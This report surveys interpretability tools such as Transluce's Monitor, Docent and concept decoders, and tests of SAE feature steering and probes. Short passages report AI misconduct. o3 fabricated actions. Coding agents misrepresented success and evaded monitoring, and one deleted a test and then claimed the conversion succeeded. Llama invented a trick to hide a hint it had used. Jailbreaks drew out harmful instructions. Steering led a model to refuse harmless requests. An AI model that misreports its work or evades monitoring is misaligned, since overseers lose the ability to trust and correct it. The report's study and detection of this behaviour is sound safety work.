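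Editing a neuron is simpler than editing an SAE feature, because setting a neuron's output to zero removes exactly what it adds to the residual stream, with no error term to restore. Monitor could also change neurons in many layers at once, which might help with the concepts that McGrath and colleagues suspected a model builds over several layers. However, the neurons cover only what the MLP blocks write, so users could not directly control what the attention blocks added.

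The descriptions also suited the first ranking better than the second. Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons with the most influence on a token were often only moderately active, while the descriptions covered extreme activations. A user who asked why the model had chosen a word could therefore get a list of the right neurons with inaccurate descriptions. Pilot tests also showed that the assistant sometimes missed informative groups, and that steering needed more precise descriptions that excluded related texts where the neuron was inactive.

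### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

Monitor's best-known use was on Llama's tendency to say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11 when asked to compare them. As decimals, 9.8 is larger, since it equals 9.80. Many language models made this mistake at the time, and the usual guess was that they were comparing 8 with 11.

Transluce found neurons for dates among those that influenced the answer. This suggests a more specific explanation, because 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the calendar. When Transluce suppressed these neurons, the model got the comparison right. Choi and colleagues also mention "bible" neurons that turned up in Monitor on texts with no biblical content. These probably belong to the same explanation, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

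The suppression matters because an active date neuron could have been a harmless by-product of seeing "9.11". If removing the neuron changes the answer, it must have contributed to the error. Monitor was more useful here for diagnosing the error than for fixing it. A model without its date neurons would presumably be worse at questions about dates, and a developer who only wanted correct arithmetic could give the model a calculator.

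### From neurons to transcripts

Transluce's next major tool, Docent, came out in 2025 and analyses the transcripts of *agents* rather than models' activations. Agents are language models that work through a task over many turns using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, so few people will read one in full, let alone a thousand.

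Transluce explained the broader reasoning behind this change in *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors from the end of 2025. The appeal starts from the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that simple methods with a lot of data and computing power beat methods that experts design by hand. AI systems produce huge amounts of data about themselves, including transcripts, replies to varied prompts and neuron activations. Transluce wanted to train AI assistants to understand all this data and explain it to people. In this approach, activations are one source of evidence among several. The appeal lists Monitor among Transluce's achievements and does not claim that steering had failed.

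Docent needs only text, so unlike Monitor it also works on closed models. This is another advantage of transcripts for an organisation that wants to hold AI companies to account. In 2025, Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. An outsider can find this kind of problem by reading what a model writes.

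Customers load transcripts through a Python library, by uploading files or with their own script. Transluce says users can then ask an AI agent a question, such as why a model fails on a certain benchmark, and get a report. They can also search transcripts by meaning and cluster similar results. To measure how common a behaviour is, Docent helps users turn a vague word such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that an LLM judge can apply to every transcript.

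Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a command line. Transluce reran the benchmark, saw a gap of 11.4 points, and used Docent to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks. In under an hour it had a likely explanation. The newer model timed out in 49 percent of runs, against 29 percent for the older one, and the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one was ahead by 7 points. This comparison leaves out the slowest tasks, so it does not prove that the newer model would do better with unlimited time.

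Docent can also be used to look for misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce's own staff. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. This could be caught without inspecting neurons because the transcript included the agent's reasoning, which mentioned the deletion. Transcripts are less useful when a model omits important information.

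In Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), the Docent team warned that coding agents can misread data or pick convenient examples without any sign of it in the finished report. Docent now lets an agent write its analysis as a plan, which a person can inspect step by step in a web interface. A simulator had checked the neuron descriptions automatically by comparing each prediction with a real output, but there is usually no measured output to check an answer against for a question like "why did this agent fail?"

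### Predictive Concept Decoders

Transluce returned to studying activations in December 2025 with a method based on the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods that scale with computation tend to outperform hand-designed ones. The explainer that wrote Monitor's descriptions had learned to describe one neuron at a time. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations.

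The system has two parts. The *encoder* takes an activation $x$ from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measures how strongly it expresses each of 32,768 learned concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest:

$$x' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and $W_{emb}$ turns those values back into a list of the original length. The *decoder* is a copy of the same Llama model with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives $x'$ in place of ordinary words, followed by a question in English, and writes an answer.

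The encoder does not receive the question, so the 16 concepts it outputs have to be useful for many different questions. Those concepts are the decoder's only information about the original activation. A person who doubts an answer can look up the concepts behind it. Huang and colleagues labelled all 32,768 possible concepts with the procedure Transluce had used for neurons.

The formula is nearly that of an SAE, but instead of learning to rebuild the activation, the two parts learn together to predict text. Huang and colleagues cut passages from web pages into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama read the first two pieces, the encoder compressed the activations from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third:

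$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, X')$$

where $s_t$ is a token of the third piece, $s_{<t}$ is the part of that piece before it, and $X'$ is the compressed activations. This needs no labelled data, only text. In a second stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

Nearly a third of the concepts stopped activating during a training run of 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues then added a loss term that pushed inactive concepts towards activations they almost matched, which kept more than 90 percent of the concepts in use.

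They compared the system mainly with LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the entire activation with no list of concepts in between, and with asking Llama directly. On questions about users' gender and age, which they had left out of training, the decoder was about as accurate as LatentQA once it had enough training text, so limiting it to a short list of concepts reduced its accuracy little. When they replaced the encoder with an SAE trained separately, the decoder did poorly, so training the two parts together mattered.

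Harder tests had more mixed results. In one, Huang and colleagues used three kinds of jailbreak to get Llama to give dangerous instructions. They then gave the decoder only the activations from the prompt and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. For a jailbreak that hid the request in a story about a dream, the decoder identified the harmful subject 50 percent of the time, while LatentQA and Llama itself did so less than 30 percent of the time. For a more complicated jailbreak, in which three characters tell a story one word at a time, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though it had never been trained on such inputs.

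Another test gave Llama a homework question about a very large prime number and a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually made up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much more likely to report the hint. Again, the decoder without the concept limit did best, and LatentQA came a close second. The version with the limit, which a person can check, did reasonably well only after the longest training run tested.

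The system was also better than LatentQA or Llama at naming a concept that the researchers had added to Llama's activations, without being trained to do so. But when the researchers assessed the lists of concepts directly, an ordinary SAE's concepts were more relevant on average. Given more training text and 50 active features instead of 16, SAEs also overtook the new encoder in how well their labels predicted activity. The encoder's scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions, instead of its activations, levelled off too, so the training objective is the likely cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting text may be too easy for the encoder to keep learning from it.

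They also returned to the decimal comparisons, asking the decoder what non-numerical concepts Llama was considering when it compared numbers such as 9.9 and 9.11. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of cases, and concepts labelled as dates were among the most active in over 90 percent. This agrees with Monitor's result, which has stronger evidence because it came from changing the model.

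Their other example has no such support. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose label includes legal contexts was highly active in 48 of the 50 cases, but the label also includes full stops and references to future events, which could fit almost any text. Showing that liability had anything to do with the refusals would require a comparison with harmless requests, or an edit like the one in Monitor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design an experiment that tests why a model refused.

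### Availability, users and funding

By November 2026, Docent was the only product in the menu of Transluce's website. The site's *Research* page lists Monitor as a report from October 2024 and shows no later updates to it. Transluce no longer appears to be actively developing Monitor as a product, but developers can still build on the method using a toolkit it has published for describing and editing a model's features. Transluce has also continued its research on activations. In August 2026 it published a report on scaling up "activation oracles", models that answer questions about activations, to models with a trillion parameters. Its other reports that year were mostly about model behaviour, including mental health evaluations and investigations of AI agents that had targeted government websites.

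Docent is in public alpha, an early version that anyone can try. By the end of 2025, more than 25 organisations had used it, according to Transluce. They included the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the safety organisations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and research groups at Princeton and the University of Illinois. Anthropic also used Docent in its pre-release safety analysis of Claude 4.

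Transluce was trying to raise $11 million. Most of its funding came from donations, and about 20 percent was earned revenue. It hoped to build the earned revenue into a sustainable business and use donations for public-interest work that customers would not pay for. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, states that it received no revenue from AI developers as organisations in 2025, which implies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid nothing for any use they made of Docent that year.

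In 2025, 32 percent of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce evaluates models from both companies. The share from people with ties to developers could be higher, because the policy counts only donors who were employees when they gave.

The policy forbids funding that would give a donor editorial control or rule out a line of research. Staff with a significant financial interest in a developer may not evaluate its systems, and Transluce holds no shares in developers. It may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses this, but it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, and its six-week pilot at OpenAI that winter was also unpaid. These rules address staff conflicts of interest better than those of donors. An unrestricted gift gives the donor no say over a report,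 but Transluce still relies on receiving more gifts in later years, and the policy's main safeguard against that dependence is publishing the percentages.

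## Tests of feature steering against simpler methods, 2024 to 2025

Most early demonstrations of steering did not compare it with simpler methods. They showed that an edit could change a reply, for example by giving it a pirate voice or correcting a decimal. Customers also needed to know what else the edit changed, and whether adding a sentence to the prompt would have worked as well. Researchers began measuring both in October 2024, and the results were mostly unfavourable to SAE features.

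### How far a feature can be turned

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used Claude 3 Sonnet and the largest of the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues had trained on it. The team picked 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and steered each at nine strengths, from −20 to 20. At every setting, they tested the model's knowledge with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and PubMedQA (medical research). They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions designed to show whether a model relies on stereotypes.

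Steering any of the 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy. Outside that range accuracy fell steeply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. Anthropic's team was surprised that one range fitted every feature, but the range probably doesn't apply to other models and dictionaries. If Anthropic and Goodfire both measured strength in multiples of a feature's highest observed value, Goodfire's pirate edit was already causing factual errors at about a tenth of Anthropic's limit.

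Within the safe range, the edits changed the model's answers, but not always in the intended way. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent, though users might have expected a decrease from the label. It also increased the age bias score by 13 percent. On questions about immigration, a feature for opposition to abortion shifted the answers by 21.6 percent, while the feature for immigration itself shifted them by only 3.9 percent.

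Two features did better. Setting "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 cut the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent without making the model less accurate on BBQ. A neutrality feature also tended to reduce bias in all nine categories, perhaps with a slight loss of accuracy. Anthropic chose these two features after seeing the results and estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, so the finding needs to be replicated.

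The study also compared steering with prompting on a small scale, using the questions about abortion and immigration. Prompts had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering. Off-target effects are therefore not unique to feature steering, but the result also gave developers little reason to prefer it to prompting.

### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, compared feature steering with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts. In its steering test, each method is given a concept and an ordinary instruction, and must produce a reply that fits both. In an example from *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction is a question about where to visit today.

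An LLM judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. A model that ignores the concept and answers normally therefore gets zero, as does one that repeats "bridge" endlessly. An ordinary average would give the first model a fairly high 1.33, from scores of 0, 2 and 2, and would also give the second some credit.

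*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reprints AxBench's scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The two columns are for concepts taken from SAEs at different layers.

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction in the input | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
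| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one direction learned from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | Adds one direction calculated from examples | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Raises one feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE. The most awkward comparison for a company selling features, however, is with the difference of means, which takes a few lines of code:

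$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\text{with}}$ is the average activation over texts that contain the concept, and $\bar{x}_{\text{without}}$ is the average over texts that do not. Adding $v$ to the model's activations requires some example texts but no dictionary or labels, and it scored higher than the SAE at both layers.

The comparison may have been unfair to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that developers train chat models to follow prompts, so the prompting baseline can seem unfair. This is a fair scientific objection, but it doesn't matter to a customer choosing the method that works. The labels are a more serious problem. AxBench took the SAE's concepts from labels on Neuronpedia, an open catalogue of features. When another model had labelled a feature wrongly, the SAE lost points for failing to produce something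 the feature had never represented. AxBench also used one steering strength for all features. Both choices could make the features look worse than they were.

### Choosing features by what they do

Arad and colleagues thought that AxBench had steered with the wrong features, because it had relied on labels for what activates them. They therefore devised a quick test of a feature's effect on the output:

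1. Convert the feature's decoder direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the 20 tokens it favours most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up strongly.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest as the next token.

The feature's output score is then approximately

$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

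where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. (The full definition subtracts the same quantity for the unedited model, which is negligible for a neutral opening.) A feature that makes one of its own favoured tokens very likely scores close to 1.

In Gemma 2, a feature in layer 8 that activated on the word "primary" had an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 scored 0.81, and when steered at the right strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. More generally, features in the first half of the model mostly tracked the input, features in the last third mostly promoted particular output tokens, and few did both. This pattern may explain why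 McGrath and colleagues had found that some of Goodfire's features steered well while others that looked very similar did almost nothing.

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The SAE scored 0.546 at layer 20, close to ReFT-r1, and 0.470 at layer 31, above ReFT-r1. Without the filter, it scored 0.293 and 0.387 in the same rerun, so the filter improved the scores by 86 percent and 21 percent. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's published figures. The rest of that improvement came from differences in the rerun, such as a new sample of instructions or an inconsistent judge.

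The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the other methods' scores cover the full list. In an earlier experiment on the same models, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60 percent of features. That loss is acceptable to a researcher looking for features that steer well, but a customer who needs one particular behaviour may find no suitable feature left.

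Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written descriptions of features with tags that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and used that share to predict the post's tags. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

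With the new labels, features from several forums scored about as well on AxBench as the original LoRA baseline, but still below prompting. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, which suggests that most of the gain came from something else, most likely the accurate labels. But the procedure started with what the SAE had learned and kept the clearest cases, so it doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production.

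Auto Steer, which chose features by how well they separated two sets of machine-written examples, had a related problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of ranking features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour and steering with the top few. Across several tasks and steering methods, other selections worked better. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, but the ranking could leave some of them out. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, much like the "echoes" that troubled McGrath and colleagues, so a short list can miss some of those features.

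The output-score filter of 2025 and the new labels of 2026 each moved SAEs from the bottom of AxBench's table to near LoRA for concepts that have a good feature, but neither moved them above prompting.

### What Auto Steer cost

These tests used research SAEs, usually with one feature at a time. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's product itself. They asked Auto Steer for 14 behaviors, such as being funny, concise, empathetic or misleading, and applied the resulting edits to both of Ember's Llama models. They then had the models reason through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject.

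For comparison, the researchers ran the same questions with no request, with the request written in the prompt, and with the prompt and Auto Steer together. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 on coherence and on how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
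| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Compared with the prompt, Auto Steer raised the behaviour score by 0.36 points on the smaller model but lowered accuracy by 19.9 percentage points. On the larger model, it raised the behaviour score by 0.46 points and lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points.

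These averages combine two different kinds of request. Exam answers are already professional and technical, so requests for those qualities left little to change. The changes were larger for behaviours that exam answers normally lack. On the smaller model, humour rose from the lowest possible score to near the top of the scale, but accuracy fell to 32.2 percent and coherence to 1.4. When the request was to be educational and accessible, accuracy fell to 24.7 percent, about the same as random guessing among four options. Some of this loss came from replies that never reached an answer in the required format. Sprejer and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, as a customer would.

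Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance between behaviour and accuracy. Prompting preserved accuracy, but on the 70B model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. It may have preserved accuracy partly because it left the replies nearly unchanged. A more forceful prompt might have produced more humour, possibly with some loss of accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

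The other big gap is that they tested only the strength Auto Steer chose. That was a reasonable way to evaluate the product, since customers would get that strength by default, and Goodfire did advise customers to test edits before relying on them. A weaker edit might have kept some of the behaviour with much milder side effects, though Goodfire's own pirate test suggests that the useful range of strengths would have been narrow.

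Steering without SAEs can also damage a model's performance. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tested four steering methods that use no dictionary. On one of its tasks, two of them cut the MMLU score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.66 to 0.49. A third, contrastive activation addition, which calculates its direction from pairs of contrasting examples, left the score at 0.66. None of the four lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by more than 0.01. The loss evidently depends heavily on the direction, the strength and the model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that using SAE features to steer Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusal lowered its benchmark scores and made it refuse harmless requests more often.

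### Days of the week on a circle

Users of the Ember demo had found that steering worked only within a narrow range, since too little did nothing and too much produced gibberish. *Thinking in Silico*, the Cognitive Revolution's notes to an August 2026 podcast interview, summarises an explanation from Dan Balsam, Goodfire's co-founder and chief technology officer. He suggested that many concepts lie along curved surfaces in the space of activations, while steering pushes in a straight line. In his account, the push soon leaves the surface and reaches activations unlike any the model normally produces, which the later layers have never learned to handle.

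The days of the week are Balsam's example. A model represents them as a wheel, which is an efficient way to store facts such as that Tuesday follows Monday and that Monday follows Sunday. Suppose the wheel is a circle of radius 1, with the seven days evenly spaced around it. If Monday is at (1, 0), Friday is four-sevenths of the way round, at about (−0.90, −0.43). The steering vector from Monday to Friday is the difference between them:

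$$v = (-0.90, -0.43) - (1, 0) = (-1.90, -0.43)$$

Adding $v$ to Monday gives Friday, as intended, but the edit fails at half or twice that strength. Adding half of $v$ gives (0.05, −0.22), near the centre of the circle, where there is no day. Adding twice $v$ gives (−2.80, −0.87), nearly three times as far from the centre as any day.

The same vector also fails for other starting points. Four days after Wednesday is Sunday, at (0.62, −0.78). But adding $v$ to Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), gives (−2.12, 0.54), which is outside the circle and on the wrong side. To move any day forward by four, an edit has to rotate the activation:

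$$x' = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} x, \qquad \theta = 4 \times \frac{360^\circ}{7} \approx 206^\circ$$

A rotation keeps every intermediate point on the circle. Goodfire reports that steering along such curves works much better than cutting across them, and says it has used this method to control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped part of a protein.

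An ordinary SAE is poorly suited to this because each of its features is a single direction with a strength. It can have one feature for Monday and another for Friday, but its dictionary doesn't record that they belong to the same circle.

The narrow range alone is weak evidence for curvature, because a large enough push would take the activation beyond anything the model normally produces even if every concept were a perfectly straight line. Curvature also doesn't easily explain all of AxBench's results. ReFT-r1 also adds a single straight direction, yet it scored more than three times as high as the SAE at layer 20, so the choice of direction must account for much of the difference. In addition, some concepts, such as talking like a pirate, have no obvious circular structure. The best support for curvature would come from comparing curved and straight edits of the same concept at matched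 strengths, on tasks like those Sprejer and colleagues used.

### Detecting harmful intent

Balsam still held the older view that a straight direction is enough to *read* a concept. For instance, a linear probe can separate Monday from the other six days on the circle with a single line. But SAE features had a different problem in detection tests, where a plain probe usually performs better.

AxBench's second test measured how well methods detect whether a text contains each of 500 concepts. According to Peng and colleagues, four methods did this better than the SAE, including logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, and asking a language model. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tested conditions that might favour SAEs, with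 few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

The most influential result came in March 2025 from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs used in many of these studies. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to rely on accidental patterns in its training data than one that can use thousands of numbers.

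They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts were deliberately misleading, such as a request only to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

The plain linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar set. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

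The team also trained linear probes on activations that the SAE had reconstructed, with no limit on the number of features. Performance fell by at most 0.0024 on familiar prompts, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that the probes needed for unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They kept SAEs as a tool but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. The probe results alone would not have led them to this decision. They also cited negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, along with known faults such as missing features. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

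In a discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Marks objected that the experiment didn't really test SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not help, Marks argued, because a classifier that uses a few human concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. On this view, the result was evidence against using interpretability for the task at all. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a gap this large means the SAE failed to find the right concept, whatever the reason.

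Of the two, the reply is more relevant to anyone buying a detector. A company with labelled examples could cheaply train a linear probe without using a dictionary, although Rakuten later chose SAE probes to detect personal data.

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had gone further. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described its shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that researchers can check on current models. Nanda's example was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being evaluated, in which simple activation steering had been more effective than complex methods. DeepMind had therefore lost enthusiasm for SAEs and the hope of complete understanding, but not for steering in general.

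### Concepts nobody asked for

Peng and colleagues accept nearly all of these negative results but argue that they come from one kind of task, in which a person names the concept at the start, as in steering and detection. Prompts, probes and fine-tuning all work well when the concept is known. An SAE has the advantage when the task is to find the concept, much as Templeton and colleagues had expected.

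The main example is a method for finding what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about surprise get more clicks. In tests, this method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older methods of sorting texts by topic, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

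Unreliable features do less harm when researchers use them to find hypotheses than when they use them as detectors. If a feature for surprise misses half the surprising headlines, a detector built on it misses them too. But once researchers have used the feature to form a hypothesis about surprise, they can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without using the SAE again.

DeepMind's project had one success of this kind. While comparing harmful and harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for telling them apart responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The SAE therefore helped them correct this problem before the main experiment, in which the improved probe outperformed the SAE.

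SAEs have alternatives even for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets without an SAE by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Marks mentions an exercise in which researchers had to work out what was wrong with a model, and says that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

Marks also sees a use between the two kinds of task, when people know which concept they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier has to guess people's professions from biographies, and profession goes together with gender in all the available examples. Nobody can train a probe for gender alone on such data, but a person can read the feature labels and switch off the features about gender. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully, but later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies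 also worked well, which suggested that the task was easier than they had thought.

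## What customers used feature-level tools for, 2025 to 2026

The tests up to the end of 2025 suggested that SAE features were better suited to discovery than to steering or detection. Customers' uses of the tools fit this pattern fairly well, with one large exception at Rakuten.

Goodfire's customers were the best documented. Rakuten received a detector that runs in production. The Arc Institute, Prima Mente and the Mayo Clinic received scientific findings, and a robotics team received a diagnosis of a model that behaved unstably.

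### A product or a research team

Anyone could sign up for Ember and use its search and steering functions without help from Goodfire, but there is little public evidence of what they did with them. Contrary Research reports that at a hackathon in November 2024, shortly before the public launch, more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's API to detect attacks on models, remove hazardous behaviours and prototype safety features. A slide in Bissell's 2025 talk listed the company Variance, alongside Rakuten and Haize Labs, among its examples of guardrails.

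The results with published figures came from research projects in which Goodfire's staff did much of the work. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* describes a joint technical team formed by the two companies, and its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* describes Goodfire's scientists joining Prima Mente's own team. Both pages list the "Ember Platform" as the service provided, but in these projects Ember was a toolkit for Goodfire's staff and the people working with them. The public API could not have done either job, because it served two Llama models, each with one ready-made SAE. Prima Mente's model processes DNA, and Rakuten's detector used a new SAE that Goodfire trained partly on Japanese text.

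By February 2026, Goodfire's stated business model was custom work, which *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* offered to "a few select design partners". The published accounts give no contract terms, so it is unclear what any of these customers paid.

| Customer or partner | What it received | Main tool | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | A detector in production | SAE probe | Goodfire's website, in a post written with Rakuten staff |
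| Arc Institute | A catalogue of features in its genome model | SAE | A paper in *Nature* with Goodfire co-authors |
| Prima Mente | A candidate sign of Alzheimer's in blood | SAE, then a simple classifier | Goodfire's website |
| Mayo Clinic | Predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants | Probes without an SAE | A preprint and an open dataset |
| Unnamed robotics team | A diagnosis of its model | Inspection of activations | Goodfire's website |
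| Radical AI | A better way to search for materials | Probe without an SAE | Goodfire's website, in a post written with Radical AI staff |

The results for Rakuten, Prima Mente, the robotics team and Radical AI therefore come only from the vendor, which wrote jointly with the customer in two cases.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten's customers sometimes type names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses into its AI agents. The company wanted to remove these details before passing messages to outside model providers. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that a detector for these details was checking all of Rakuten's user queries every day.

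The detector had to classify individual tokens, because Rakuten wanted to remove the personal data and keep the rest of the message. It also had to work in English and Japanese and have high recall, meaning that it should catch nearly all the personal data, even if it raised some false alarms. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train it on real customers' data, so the team trained it on messages written by a language model and then tested it on real ones.

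Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector built around a "sidecar", a small model that reads each message but never answers it. The sidecar was Llama 3.1 8B, and the detector works in four steps:

1. Cut the message into overlapping chunks of up to 128 tokens.
2. Run each chunk through Llama and collect every token's activation at layer 12.
3. Use the SAE's encoder to convert the activations into values for 32,768 features, keeping only the strongest.
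4. Give each token's feature values to a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, which labels the token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

The decoder plays no part, since nothing goes back into the model.

Goodfire compared this SAE probe with two other kinds of probe. One skipped step 3 and read the raw activations. The other, a newer design called an attention probe, could also draw on the surrounding tokens. Goodfire also tested DeBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, and ordinary language models prompted to act as judges.

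For the probes and DeBERTa, the main measure was recall on whole items, such as a full address. An exact match meant finding precisely the right tokens, and a partial match meant flagging at least half of them as personal data of any kind. The comparison with judges used the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

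| Method | Accuracy compared with the SAE probe | Running cost compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | Lower, with a much larger drop from synthetic to real messages | About the same |
| Attention probes | Lower on real messages, but better than the raw probe | About the same |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Equal on exact matches, higher on partial matches | Probably lower, as the model is much smaller |
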